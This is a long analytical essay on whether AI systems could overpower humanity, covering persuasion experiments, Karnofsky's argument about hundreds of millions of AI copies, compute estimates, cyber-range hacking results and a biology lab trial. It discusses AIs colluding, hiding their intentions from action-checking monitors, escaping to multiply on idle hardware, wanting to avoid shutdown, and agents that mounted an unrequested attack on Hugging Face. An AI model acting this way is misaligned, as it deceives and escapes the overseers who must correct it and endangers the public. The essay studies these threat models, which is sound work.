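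*Trust and Cooperation* separates intelligence from power even more sharply. It attributes the existential threat to "super-power", which it describes as the result of putting an AI of less than human intelligence in control of something extremely dangerous. If that is right, intelligence is neither necessary nor sufficient for danger.

One way to address this is to measure influence directly. *Defining dangerous AI* (2025), a paper in the journal *AI and Ethics*, argues that artificial general intelligence is a poor guide to which systems pose the greatest risks, because the concept ignores how other agents affect an AI's abilities and strategies. The same bargaining skill, for instance, helps a seller much less when there are five competitors than when there are none. The paper formally models what it calls power-intelligence, an agent's capacity to exert influence across a "resemblance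 class", which is a set of similar environments that contain other agents. We might judge an AI's power-intelligence, for example, by how much it could influence prices across many markets that resemble today's. Legg and Hutter's formula, by contrast, includes countless puzzles in which an agent is alone.

Under the paper's definition, an AI with high power-intelligence is dangerous only if its relationship with other agents might also give it an incentive to harm them. The paper examines relationships including competition, dependence and complementarity. An AI that competes with a town for electricity might gain by cutting off the town's supply. But if the AI depends on the town's technicians for repairs, cutting off their electricity would also harm the AI. In a complementary relationship, each side contributes something the other lacks, so both do better.

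The paper considers this concept more informative than AGI or the usual idea of a "power-seeking" intelligence. The concept has an obvious advantage over AGI, since an AI could match humans at every intellectual task and influence nobody, while a narrower system might influence millions. But the result depends on which situations we count as similar, because an AI that can dominate online markets may be powerless in a war.

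There may also be no single scale for measuring power. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) argues that different ways of comparing an agent's options can rank the same two situations differently. To adapt one of its examples, suppose there are ten possible outcomes. Anna can rule out any one of them, and chance then picks evenly among the other nine. Ben can't rule any out, but he can make one outcome three times as likely as each of the others. Anna is in a better position to avoid one particular disaster, because she can rule it out, while Ben has a 1 in 12 chance of suffering it. But Ben is more likely to get one particular prize, with a 25% chance compared with Anna's 11% or so. Humanity could end up in Anna's position, able to veto the worst things an AI might do but with little say in what happens otherwise.

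For practical purposes, we may not need a complete ranking. *Not all capabilities will be created equal* proposes that an AI's capabilities matter to existential risk only if they contribute to its "situated strategic power". An AI that can't physically solve a Rubik's Cube could pay or persuade a person to do it, so this weakness would hardly limit its power. Persuasion is more important than most skills because it can make up for others that an AI lacks.

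### What experiments on persuasion show

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments, totalling 18,978 conversations, that compared AI models with human persuaders. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI that tried to persuade them, and then rated it again. Nobody told them which they were talking to. For comparison, other participants chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

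The human persuaders included the top performers from a tournament of 1,154 members of the public and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The professional canvassers had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers. All results are in points on the 100-point scale.

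| Human persuaders | How far they shifted opinion | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers from the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI's results varied slightly between comparisons, so the two columns do not always add up to the same total. Coached debaters spent two four-hour sessions with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. They did not become significantly more persuasive.

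The AI seems to have won mainly by providing more information. It wrote 294 words per message on average and answered in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When the researchers made the AI write short messages at human speed, it only tied with the coached debaters. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones. So the experiments are evidence of something like Bostrom's speed superintelligence rather than of an AI with secret ways to control minds. This distinction matters little to someone arguing with the AI, because it would not normally be limited to human speed.

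In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity increased the average donation by 6.6 pence compared with the control group, while the AI increased it by 21.3 pence. Narayanan and Kapoor had predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. Giving a few pence to a good cause is a very mild example of acting against one's own interests, so the result counts only slightly against their prediction.

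Most of the persuasive effect had worn off when Hackenburg and colleagues questioned participants from the first three experiments again five to ten months later. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. Participants in the charity experiment had another £1 to divide about four and a half months after their conversation, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much they gave. Repeated conversations might make the effect last, but the researchers did not test this.

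Political power requires much more than changing people's opinions. Officials and soldiers have to carry out a leader's orders, sometimes making great sacrifices, while the leader's rivals try to win them over. The participants in these experiments talked to strangers about policies, and no one argued the other side. In a real political contest, both sides might have equally persuasive AIs. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that influence could then pass to the companies that supply the AIs, since they can decide which positions their models argue for.

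Small effects could still decide a close election if an AI reached enough people. The political conversations typically lasted 14 minutes, so talking to ten million voters would take about 2.3 million hours. That is more than a thousand years of full-time work for one canvasser, but many copies of an AI could do it in a day. Getting voters to take part would be harder. The researchers paid participants about £12 an hour, and at that rate ten million conversations would cost £28 million. A government or a large company could afford this, but an AI with no money would first have to persuade someone to pay.

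## Whether many human-level AIs would be enough

Holden Karnofsky argues in Cold Takes that AIs could become numerous and rich enough to overpower humanity even if none were much cleverer than a capable person. He briefly repeats the usual case that a superintelligence could defeat us, but this argument does not rely on it. Many copies of an AI could reach far more voters than any canvasser, and he thinks numbers would bring a similar advantage in nearly all intellectual work.

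### The population argument

His argument has five steps:

1. Someone develops a human-level AI, able to do a remote worker's job.
2. Developing it takes far more computing power than running it, so the developer can run an enormous number of copies.
3. The copies earn money and do research. The money buys more computers and the research gets more out of each one, so the AIs multiply until their numbers and resources rival humanity's.
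4. The AIs coordinate against humans.
5. A population with human skills that rivals humanity in size, and works together to defeat it, could succeed.

Software generally has the property in step 2. For example, Microsoft spent a fortune developing Windows, but anyone with a suitable computer can run it cheaply. For step 3, Karnofsky supposes that each copy might be as skilled as a highly paid scientist, engineer or trader, and that together they could build a "virtual economy" at least as big as the human one. Step 4 is an assumption, so someone who doubts that AIs would cooperate can accept his reasoning without expecting the outcome.

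To make step 5 plausible, he asks readers to imagine a huge and fast-growing population of highly skilled humans on another planet who are trying to bring down our civilisation using only the internet. We would be right to worry, even though they would be no smarter than us and could not touch anything on Earth. The comparison leaves out one weakness of the AIs, which is that they would start out on computers we own and supply with electricity, whereas people on another planet would have their own power stations.

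### Several hundred million copies

Karnofsky takes his figures from a report by Ajeya Cotra, which uses the human brain and other biological comparisons to estimate how much computing power advanced AI will need. He supposes that human-level AI arrives in about 2036, that training it takes 10³⁰ operations, and that each copy needs 10¹⁴ operations a second to run. A year has about 3.16 × 10⁷ seconds, so the computing power that trained the AI could instead provide

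10³⁰ / (10¹⁴ × 3.16 × 10⁷) ≈ 317 million copy-years,

where a copy-year is one copy running for one year. Karnofsky rounds this to 300 million. He puts the world's working-age population at about five billion, so the copies would equal roughly 6% of it, within the range of 5–10% that he gives. They would outnumber the staff of Intel or Google by more than a thousand to one, and the active and reserve members of the American armed forces by more than a hundred to one.

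The result measures an amount of work, and the number of copies that could run at once depends on how long training took. If training took a year, the same computers could run 317 million copies at once. If it took three months, the computers must have been four times as fast and could run nearly 1.3 billion. Copies can also run for all 8,760 hours in a year, while a full-time employee works about 2,000, so at human speed 317 million copy-years would equal almost 1.4 billion years of full-time work.

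Training such a system might be too expensive for anyone. In 2021 a dollar bought about 10¹⁷ operations, so 10³⁰ of them would have cost $10 trillion, or roughly a tenth of the world's annual output. Karnofsky's scenario therefore requires computing to become much cheaper. Oddly, it also implies that the more computing power human-level AI takes to train, the more copies its developer can run afterwards. If researchers could train it with a thousandth of the computing power, the same calculation would give 317,000 copy-years, although anyone with more computers could run more.

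### The same calculation with recent figures

We can repeat the calculation with figures for existing AI models. This is only an illustration, because it treats these models as human-level even though they cannot do everything a remote worker can.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the computing power used in AI, estimates that training Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. In July 2026 it still listed this as the largest known training run, though companies may have kept larger ones to themselves. To work out the cost of running a copy, we need the model's size and speed. A model's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and some models use only a fraction of them, the active parameters, at any one time. A token is a piece of text that averages about three-quarters of a word. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI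 deploy* counts two operations per active parameter for each token. With 100 billion active parameters and 50 tokens a second, one copy needs

2 × 10¹¹ × 50 = 10¹³ operations a second,

or about 3 × 10²⁰ a year. Dividing 5 × 10²⁶ by this gives about 1.6 million copy-years. That is 200 times fewer than Karnofsky's figure, because the training run is 2,000 times smaller while each copy is ten times cheaper to run. For comparison, the world's largest employer has 2.1 million staff.

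Changing one assumption at a time shows how much the answer depends on each.

| Assumption changed | Copy-years |
|---|---|
| None | 1.6 million |
| Training takes 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations | 480,000 |
| 50 billion active parameters | 3.2 million |
| 300 billion active parameters | 530,000 |
| 8.3 tokens a second | 9.5 million |

The training figure is uncertain. The Grok 4 estimate rests largely on public statements by xAI that Epoch AI describes as often vague. The lower value in the table, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, is an estimate that Epoch AI itself labels speculative.

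The assumed size may be too small. The range of 50 to 300 billion active parameters is Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5, not Grok 4. Training on a token takes about three times as many operations as producing one, so 5 × 10²⁶ operations would train a model with 100 billion active parameters on more than 800 trillion tokens. Developers who publish their token counts have typically reported tens of trillions, so Grok 4 is probably larger. If it had a trillion active parameters, the total would fall to 160,000.

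The last row of the table slows each copy to the speed of human thought, which Epoch AI puts at about 380 words a minute, or 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day. The computers still produce the same total number of tokens, so they can run more copies at once. But an AI may get less done per token than a person does. On a set of mostly software tasks, GPT-5 used between 100,000 and one million tokens to do what takes a person an hour. At 50 tokens a second, a copy would need between 33 minutes and five and a half hours to do the same work.

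Running copies also tends to use chips less efficiently than training does. Epoch AI assumes chips achieve only 5–30% of their theoretical speed when they run models for users. If training used the chips three times as efficiently, the chip time from the Grok 4 training run would be enough for only about half a million copy-years.

Another estimate, made by Epoch AI in October 2025, starts from the chips OpenAI had for running models. Epoch AI estimated that these were equivalent to 480,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, and could do the work of about seven million "digital workers". Its 90% confidence interval runs from 400,000 to around 300 million workers, and the top of that range is about as high as Karnofsky's figure for 2036. The estimate covers only tasks that AI can already do, and Epoch AI warns that OpenAI could not replace seven million employees.

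Companies may be able to run more copies than their training runs suggest, because they rarely devote most of their chips to a single run. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that a run of about 10²⁷ operations would probably have used around half of OpenAI's chips for three months. A researcher at Epoch AI said this "would be pretty irresponsible", since OpenAI needs the chips to serve customers and run experiments.

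All the world's AI chips together could support a population closer to the one Karnofsky imagines. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, the AI chips in operation at the end of 2025 were equivalent to between 12 and 16 million H100s. If they were all used only to run models, and as productively as OpenAI's chips, they would support roughly 175 to 230 million digital workers. So to reach several hundred million on present hardware, AIs would need to control nearly every AI chip and be much more capable than those Epoch AI was counting.

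Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* reports that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about thirteenfold a year since 2023. If that continued, the budget for 1.6 million copies today would pay for 21 million in a year and about 270 million in two. But AIs trying to rent computers to run more copies of themselves would have to outbid other customers. According to a May 2026 estimate listed in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them.

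### Agents already at work

Large populations of AI agents already exist. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time in August 2026 on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. That is about three times Epoch AI's estimate of the number of people employed by all the leading AI companies combined.

The 30,000 running agents can't be counted as 30,000 extra employees. One agent may be doing a job that takes a person five minutes, and the count doesn't show how many agents it would take to replace one engineer. Raj writes in *AI is now building AI* that Anthropic's model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, meaning that it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude did not work fully autonomously in any area that Anthropic measured. Anthropic's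 figures for its programming tool, Claude Code, show that in January 2026 only about 0.1% of Claude's turns lasted more than about 45 minutes before it handed back to the user. The research agents may well work for longer, because that figure covers only sessions in which a person was taking part.

A count of agents also doesn't show whether they could pursue a plan together, though there is some evidence that they can when people give them one. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an experiment in which nine agents worked on an AI safety problem, proposing hypotheses, running experiments and sharing findings on a common forum. They closed 97% of a measured performance gap, whereas two human researchers closed 23% in a week. The agents worked for a total of 800 hours, perhaps ten times as long as the researchers, at a cost of about $18,000. Anthropic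 had chosen the problem, so the experiment shows that copies can divide up research but not that they would agree on a goal of their own. However, the agents that hacked Hugging Face acted together in an attack nobody had asked for.

### Switching off the computers

People could respond to a hostile population of AIs by unplugging it, since most of the copies would run in large data centres, which are hard to hide and easy to disconnect. Karnofsky accepts that this would make things harder for the AIs, but he expects a large enough population to find a way to protect itself. The AIs would have little reason to start a fight while people could still end it so easily. He compares them to the population of a country before a revolution, who mostly avoid hopeless attacks on the government until they see a chance to win together. We would probably notice some warning signs, as people do before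 civil wars, but fighting can still break out quickly. Meanwhile the AIs would do useful work, and people would give them more computers and more responsibility because it was profitable.

For this to work, the AIs would have to hide their intentions from the people who run them. According to Anthropic figures reported by Mint, software checks every action before the company's agents carry it out, and in August it blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions. A second system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review and passes about 50 of them to people. A plot would therefore have to get past software that checks every action, but people would review very little of what the agents do. If the software were itself an AI, we would also have to consider whether it might help the plot.

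Governments might try to prevent all this by allowing very few human-level AIs to run. Karnofsky thinks this could create what the researcher Carl Shulman calls "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks". The world would be full of computers that could run human-level AIs but were doing something else, so a single AI that escaped could multiply with little competition.

A lone AI would still have a difficult start. *How dangerous is human-level AI?* asks why no human has taken over the world, and whether the same obstacles would apply to an AI. Some would not, because an AI with copies of itself is much less fragile than a person, who can die in a car accident. But a human-level AI that started an online business would probably earn no more than anyone else, because people and other AIs would already have taken the best opportunities.

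A commenter on the same post imagines a thousand obstacles on the way to world domination, each with a 1% chance of stopping the attempt. A single AI would get past all of them with probability

0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00004,

or about 1 in 23,000. If a thousand AIs tried independently, the chance that at least one would succeed is about 4%. With 100,000 it is nearly 99%. So a large population could be dangerous even if its members never cooperated, provided that people learned nothing from the early failures. In reality they would probably learn a great deal, since most of those 100,000 attempts would fail in public.

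### Whether the AIs would act together

If many companies and governments had AIs, the AIs might keep one another in check. No single company had most of the world's AI chips at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI together accounted for 20–30% of those in operation, and that Google and Meta together owned around a third of the world's computing power for AI. Karnofsky considers a balance of power a reasonable answer to many frightening stories about AI, but not to one in which AIs everywhere side with each other against humans. The outcome would then depend on the total number of AIs and the total resources on each side.

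His reply depends on the assumption that the AIs would coordinate. If each company's AIs were loyal to that company, humans would have powerful allies in any conflict. Companies have good reasons to want loyal AIs, and they could use some AIs to watch others. Competition between the companies could still turn out badly for everybody else, but that would be a different problem from a united revolt.

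Copies of the same AI might unite more easily than people do. *How Deadly Will Roughly-Human-Level AGI Be?* suggests that a colony of digital minds with identical values could be extraordinarily good at coordination. An army of loyal copies would not have to guard against soldiers stealing supplies, changing sides or overthrowing their commander, as a human army does.

But identical values don't always lead to cooperation. If identical twins each want to be king, their shared desire makes them rivals. Copies of an AI that all wanted to make as many paperclips as possible would have a common aim, whereas copies that each wanted to avoid being switched off, or to get the highest score for its own task, might betray one another.

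Conspirators must also find each other. Karnofsky mentions that AIs could open email accounts and write to one another, but an investigator could do the same and pretend to be an AI looking for allies. A copy might predict what other copies would do by asking itself what it would do, but the company that owns the model can also run a test copy and study its behaviour. Anything that helps AIs find out whether they can trust each other may also help people find out whether they can trust AIs. This makes it less likely that AIs could coordinate perfectly without people knowing anything about it, though a conspiracy is still possible.

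Human history has examples on both sides. Most slave revolts failed, even though the participants had strong reasons to unite. But in Saint-Domingue, now Haiti, enslaved people made up around nine-tenths of the population when they rebelled in 1791, and they won after thirteen years of war. Their numbers helped a great deal, but so did divisions among their opponents and the yellow fever that killed thousands of French soldiers.

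Hundreds of millions of cooperating AIs would also need organising. A manager who suddenly received a million new employees would not know what to do with most of them, and companies take years to develop the departments, rules and habits that let thousands of people work together. Copies could start at once on research that divides into separate experiments, but designing a product, testing it and getting a regulator's approval involve steps that have to happen in order. AIs could manage each other, which would solve part of the problem, but their owners would then be less able to see what was going on.

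One commenter on *How Deadly Will Roughly-Human-Level AGI Be?* objects that a huge number of fast, perfectly coordinated copies is not really "human-level", because it would be like all of humanity without the disagreements, which is "literally a superintelligence". This is a fair point by Bostrom's definition of a collective superintelligence. Such a population would be just as dangerous under either name, but Karnofsky's argument does also require something remarkable, since an enormous number of agents would have to act in unity. The commenter adds that human-level AI might at first run at a fiftieth of human speed, in which case Karnofsky's 317 million copies would do only as much thinking as about six million people in the same time.

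### Who would run the copies, and who would repair the machines

Karnofsky imagines a company developing human-level AI and using copies of it to do research and make money. But if governments thought such an AI would determine who dominated the next century, they would probably help pay for it and want much of the work to serve military purposes. The United States already restricts China's access to advanced chips. Before 2036, each country might try to steal the other's models or attack its data centres, and whichever finished second would have little time for safety testing.

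This would make a worldwide alliance of AIs harder to form, since American and Chinese systems would have different designs and run on separate networks. But it could also help the AIs in one country. To protect its AI from spies and missiles, a government might put it in a fortified site with its own power supply, guarded by people sworn to secrecy. Such a site would be very hard for outsiders to shut down. During a war, the government itself might refuse to switch off AIs it suspected of disloyalty, because doing so would mean losing to an enemy that kept its own running.

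Whoever ran the AI copies, people would have to keep the hardware working. People repair power lines and underground cables, deliver fuel and spare parts, replace failed servers and operate chip factories. AIs that can only work remotely can't do these physical jobs, even if there are hundreds of millions of them. If the AIs killed everyone, they would need a way to do all this work themselves.

The AIs might not need to replace the whole economy at once. Existing chips and machines could provide spare parts for years if nobody else were using them. But the AIs would still need enough robots to run power plants, drive lorries, mine or salvage materials and build more robots, with some in reserve in case a flood destroyed the robot factory. They probably could not do this with fewer than many thousands of robots about as dexterous as people.

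An AI that tried to build these robots in secret, or weapons to defeat an army, would run into ordinary difficulties. A large factory needs land, permits, suppliers and workers, and any of the suppliers or workers might ask what it was for. If the AI chose a remote island, it would first have to get someone to build a port, and the site would be visible to satellites. Money doesn't remove these problems, so a population of AIs could be very wealthy and still be far from having an army.

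Karnofsky replies that people would probably do most of this work for the AIs, because it would be profitable. He expects companies and armed forces to put AIs in charge of large numbers of cars, robots and drones long before any conflict, and thinks AIs could also find human allies. This is plausible, since people often work for organisations whose real aims they don't know. But it gives us some control over how dangerous a large population of AIs would be. A country could keep people in charge of repairs and limit the use of robots that can do repairs without human help. That would be expensive, and a rival country might gain an advantage by not doing the same.

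## Which abilities would be enough without general superiority

Each of Karnofsky's copies can do everything a remote worker can. An AI that could do much less might still be dangerous if it were better than anyone at a few things that matter in a struggle for power. The complaint about godlike powers would then not apply, because nobody would be claiming that the AI was better than us in general. But we would need to know which abilities matter and whether a few of them would be enough.

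### Carlsmith's three conditions

Carlsmith argues about systems that meet three conditions:

1. Advanced capabilities: the system outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that, when performed at an advanced level, grant significant power in today's world. His examples are scientific research, engineering, hacking, persuasion, and business, military or political strategy.
2. Agentic planning: it makes and carries out plans in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world.
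3. Strategic awareness: the model is accurate enough to represent what would follow from gaining or keeping power over people and the real world.

He doesn't think the first condition requires human-level AI or superintelligence. Many smaller systems working together could meet it, but they would have to automate the tasks almost completely. A program that only helps a human hacker work faster would not count.

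A system can meet one condition without the others. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, plans its moves in order to win, but its model of the world covers only the Go board. A language model that writes an excellent business plan on request isn't an agentic planner unless it chose the words to advance some objective of its own.

Which abilities give power also depends on technology and society. Someone who could forge any signature would have been much more powerful when banks relied on signatures.

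Carlsmith warns that his capability threshold is low. It is closer to a necessary condition for danger than a sufficient one, and some systems that met it might not be very threatening, even collectively. He doubts that any capability threshold is both necessary and sufficient. Persuasion, for example, is on his list, and an AI has already beaten elite debaters and professional canvassers at it without gaining control over anyone. In 2021 he estimated about a 65% chance that systems meeting all three conditions would be possible and affordable by 2070. He put the chance of catastrophe at 5%, which implies a chance of only about 8% even if such systems became possible.

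Matteucci, Avin and colleagues (2023), in *AI Systems of Concern*, group planning, strategic awareness and similar characteristics as "Property X". They would worry much less about a very capable AI with little of Property X than about one with a lot. They compare AI to power stations, whose danger depends on both how much electricity they generate and how much carbon they emit per unit of electricity. They rate AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins far better than any person can, "none/low" for Property X, and CICERO, which plays the negotiation game Diplomacy, "medium".

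Matteucci and colleagues give their highest rating to Gato, a 2022 DeepMind model that could play video games, describe pictures and move a robot arm, although specialised programs did many of these things better. A system can therefore plan in many settings and still be too incompetent to threaten anyone. But Gato was probably not strategically aware in Carlsmith's sense, because nothing suggests that it could work out what would happen if someone switched it off. Their ratings are also out of date for some products. They rated ChatGPT "low/medium" partly because it had no agency, but the agents that companies use today do have it.

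### Why "human-level" is a poor warning line

Machines don't improve evenly across tasks. They can already recall far more facts than any person and often work much faster, so by the time an AI caught up with us at the last few tasks, it would be far ahead at many others. *Where are the red lines for AI?* (2022) concludes that the line between harmless and dangerous must lie somewhere below human-level ability in most domains, although people often place it where AI matches humans at everything. Its example is an AI that can't recognise an image or control a robot but uses superhuman strategy and persuasion to manipulate people into a nuclear war.

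An AI doesn't have to be smarter than humans to be dangerous, since the example shows that danger could come before human-level AI. But a commenter on the post points out that even human-level AI might not be dangerous, because an AI trained to predict what a skilled person would do, and then do it, might keep behaving like a person.

An AI also may not need the abilities a person would use for the same job. The first chess programs to beat grandmasters probably had worse intuition about positions, but they made up for it by examining vastly more moves. Programs that could beat the best Go players had a weakness that seems even more basic. In 2023 Kellin Pelrine, an American amateur, won 14 of 15 games against a leading program by slowly surrounding its stones, a threat it failed to detect. Someone who knew of this weakness beforehand might have predicted that the program could never beat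 a professional.

An AI's failure at some task is therefore reassuring only if the task is necessary for the harm we fear. But Pelrine's games also suggest that people might be able to beat an AI that was brilliant at a few things and poor at others, if they had time to look for its weaknesses. The program beat professionals until somebody found its weakness, and then an amateur could beat it.

*Not all capabilities will be created equal* proposes a different line. It recommends watching for "strategically superhuman" agents, which are better than the best groups of humans at taking strategic action in the real world. This involves skills that we associate with successful generals, chief executives and politicians:

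- predicting how people and groups will behave
- persuading, delegating and building coalitions
- acquiring resources over several years and changing plans when circumstances change

Such an agent could get other people to do what it couldn't do itself, as in the example of the Rubik's Cube.

One commenter objects that an agent on a laptop, with no money, would not be much of a threat however good its strategy. The reply is that such an agent isn't strategically superhuman, because the definition covers what it can do in its actual situation. This answers the objection but makes the definition less useful as a warning. An agent then counts as strategically superhuman only if it has the resources to outdo the most capable groups of people, so testing its skills alone can't tell us whether it qualifies. The commenter adds that an AI with better strategy than ours and $10 billion "could do a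 fair bit of damage", which is much less than overpowering humanity.

Another commenter points out that the level of human ability an AI would have to exceed rises, because people with good AI tools are better strategists than people without them. An AI might therefore improve for years and never overtake us. The post's author accepts this possibility but expects AIs to be able to use most of the same improvements, with possible exceptions such as implants that connect computers to human brains.

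### Thresholds that companies and governments can use

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) call the term AGI unhelpful for national security policy because AI's abilities are so uneven. In 2024, AI models could solve complex physics problems but couldn't reliably count the letter "r" in "strawberry". An AI might threaten national security before it could fold clothes. They want policy to depend instead on whether AI can carry out highly sophisticated cyberattacks, do expert-level virology, or conduct AI research and development fully autonomously.

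AI companies already work in roughly this way. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework tracks biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model reaches the "High" level in biology if it could meaningfully help someone with only basic training create a known threat. It reaches the "Critical" level in cybersecurity if, for example, it could devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets given only a general goal. Under a similar policy, Anthropic introduced stricter protections for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 because it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

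In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra became the first model that OpenAI rated Critical in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *path to astra* describes the safeguards it added. In tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests designed to trick it into giving forbidden help with cyberattacks, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. Even so, if each request had an independent 8.5% chance of success, someone who tried eight times would have about an even chance of getting an answer. In practice the attempts would not be independent, and OpenAI also monitors accounts and places tighter limits on users it considers risky.

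Even "Critical" is a much lower standard than the ability to overpower humanity. The framework covers severe harm, which OpenAI defined in 2025 as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A model could cause that much harm and still leave nearly all human institutions intact.

### What tests of hacking have found

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether models can break into simulated computer networks called "cyber ranges". One range, The Last Ones, imitates a small, weakly defended company network. A full attack takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Anthropic's Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all 32. It averaged 22 steps per attempt, while the next best model, Claude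 Opus 4.6, averaged 16. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives May results for a newer version of Mythos Preview and for OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

AISI then built a harder range called Zero Energy, with stronger security and no route that its designers had deliberately left open. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports that both models solved it in every completed run. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the number of runs.

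| Range | Month of report (2026) | Model | Completed the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | April | Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 attempts |
| The Last Ones | May | Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | May | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | May | Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | December | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | December | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs |
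| Zero Energy | December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

With only ten attempts, the difference between three successes and six could easily be luck. But the newer version of Mythos Preview also solved Cooling Tower, which no model had done before, so it probably was better. Luck is a less likely explanation for the results on Zero Energy. If GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate under these conditions were below about 78%, it would have had less than a 5% chance of winning all 12 runs.

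Small improvements can make a big difference to a long attack. Suppose that the 32 steps of The Last Ones were independent and equally difficult, and that a model had to get each one right the first time. If it succeeded at each step with probability *p*, it would complete the attack with probability

*p*³².

A model that succeeded at 90% of steps would complete only about 3% of attacks. At 96.3% it would complete 30% of them, and at 98.4% it would complete 60%. Real steps differ in difficulty and models can often try again, but the calculation shows how an AI could go from almost always failing to usually succeeding without becoming much better at any one step.

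AISI's other test results are consistent with this. In February 2026, it estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete 80% of the time had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, compared with its November 2025 estimate of every eight months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends, though AISI had only six tasks of eight hours or more and few human completion times for comparison.

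The attacks are also cheap. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AISI had spent five months designing and building the range, and that the models solved it the first time AISI used it.

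However, Zero Energy was easier than a real network in several ways. Nobody was watching it during those 15 hours, so no one could respond, and AISI had turned off the models' safeguards and one of the network's security features. A setup mistake also gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended, though they still had no passwords. But AISI describes the results as "a floor, not a ceiling" and thinks larger budgets, better supporting software or a human guide could improve them.

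Two other assessments are more cautious. The security company Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra in September. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* finds that using the model in attacks could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but that the model did not succeed against fully hardened targets. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre accepts that the December results are a significant step up. But he says they don't prove that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation or evade a capable security team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

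Evasion may be the most important gap for our question, because an AI fighting humanity would face people trying to find it. Irregular scored GPT-6 Astra at 52% for evasion and GPT-5.6 Sol at 51%, so this ability barely improved in one generation. This is only one company's test, but it suggests that an AI can become much better at getting into networks without becoming much better at staying hidden in them.

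A company can restrict a model that runs on its own computers, but not one that people have downloaded. In 2025 the best downloadable, or "open-weight", models were six to ten months behind the leading models in AISI's cyber tests. In July 2026 AISI reported that the gap had narrowed, but warned that open-weight models might not match the leading models' more recent jumps. If they do match them, abilities like those of GPT-6 Astra could soon be available without OpenAI's safeguards.

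### What a laboratory trial found

The evidence on biology is more reassuring, though older. Hendrycks and colleagues note that some AI models without safeguards already outperform experts on many virology tests. But these tests measure knowledge, and biological work also requires manual skill.

Hong and colleagues published a randomised trial in February 2026 that tested whether AI helps beginners in a real laboratory. In the trial, 153 participants with little experience attempted a series of tasks related to work with viruses. About half could use AI models from mid-2025 as well as the internet, and the rest could use only the internet. The main outcome was whether a participant completed the core sequence of tasks. In the AI group 5.2% did, compared with 6.6% in the internet-only group, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

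So few people completed the sequence that the trial could not have detected a moderate benefit. On individual tasks, the AI group did slightly better overall. In that group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the other group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Hong and colleagues estimate that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 (a modest hindrance) to 2.62 (a large benefit). Models have also improved considerably since mid-2025, so the trial is weak evidence of what a beginner could do with the best models of late 2026.

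The trial is usually relevant to terrorism, but also to what an AI could do by itself. An AI without a body would need people to do its laboratory work. The trial's participants in effect filled that role, and the AI's knowledge did not make them much more skilled. This weakens the Rubik's Cube argument, which depends on the AI finding someone who already knows how to solve one. An AI could try to hire experienced biologists, but they would be more likely than beginners to realise what they were being asked to make.

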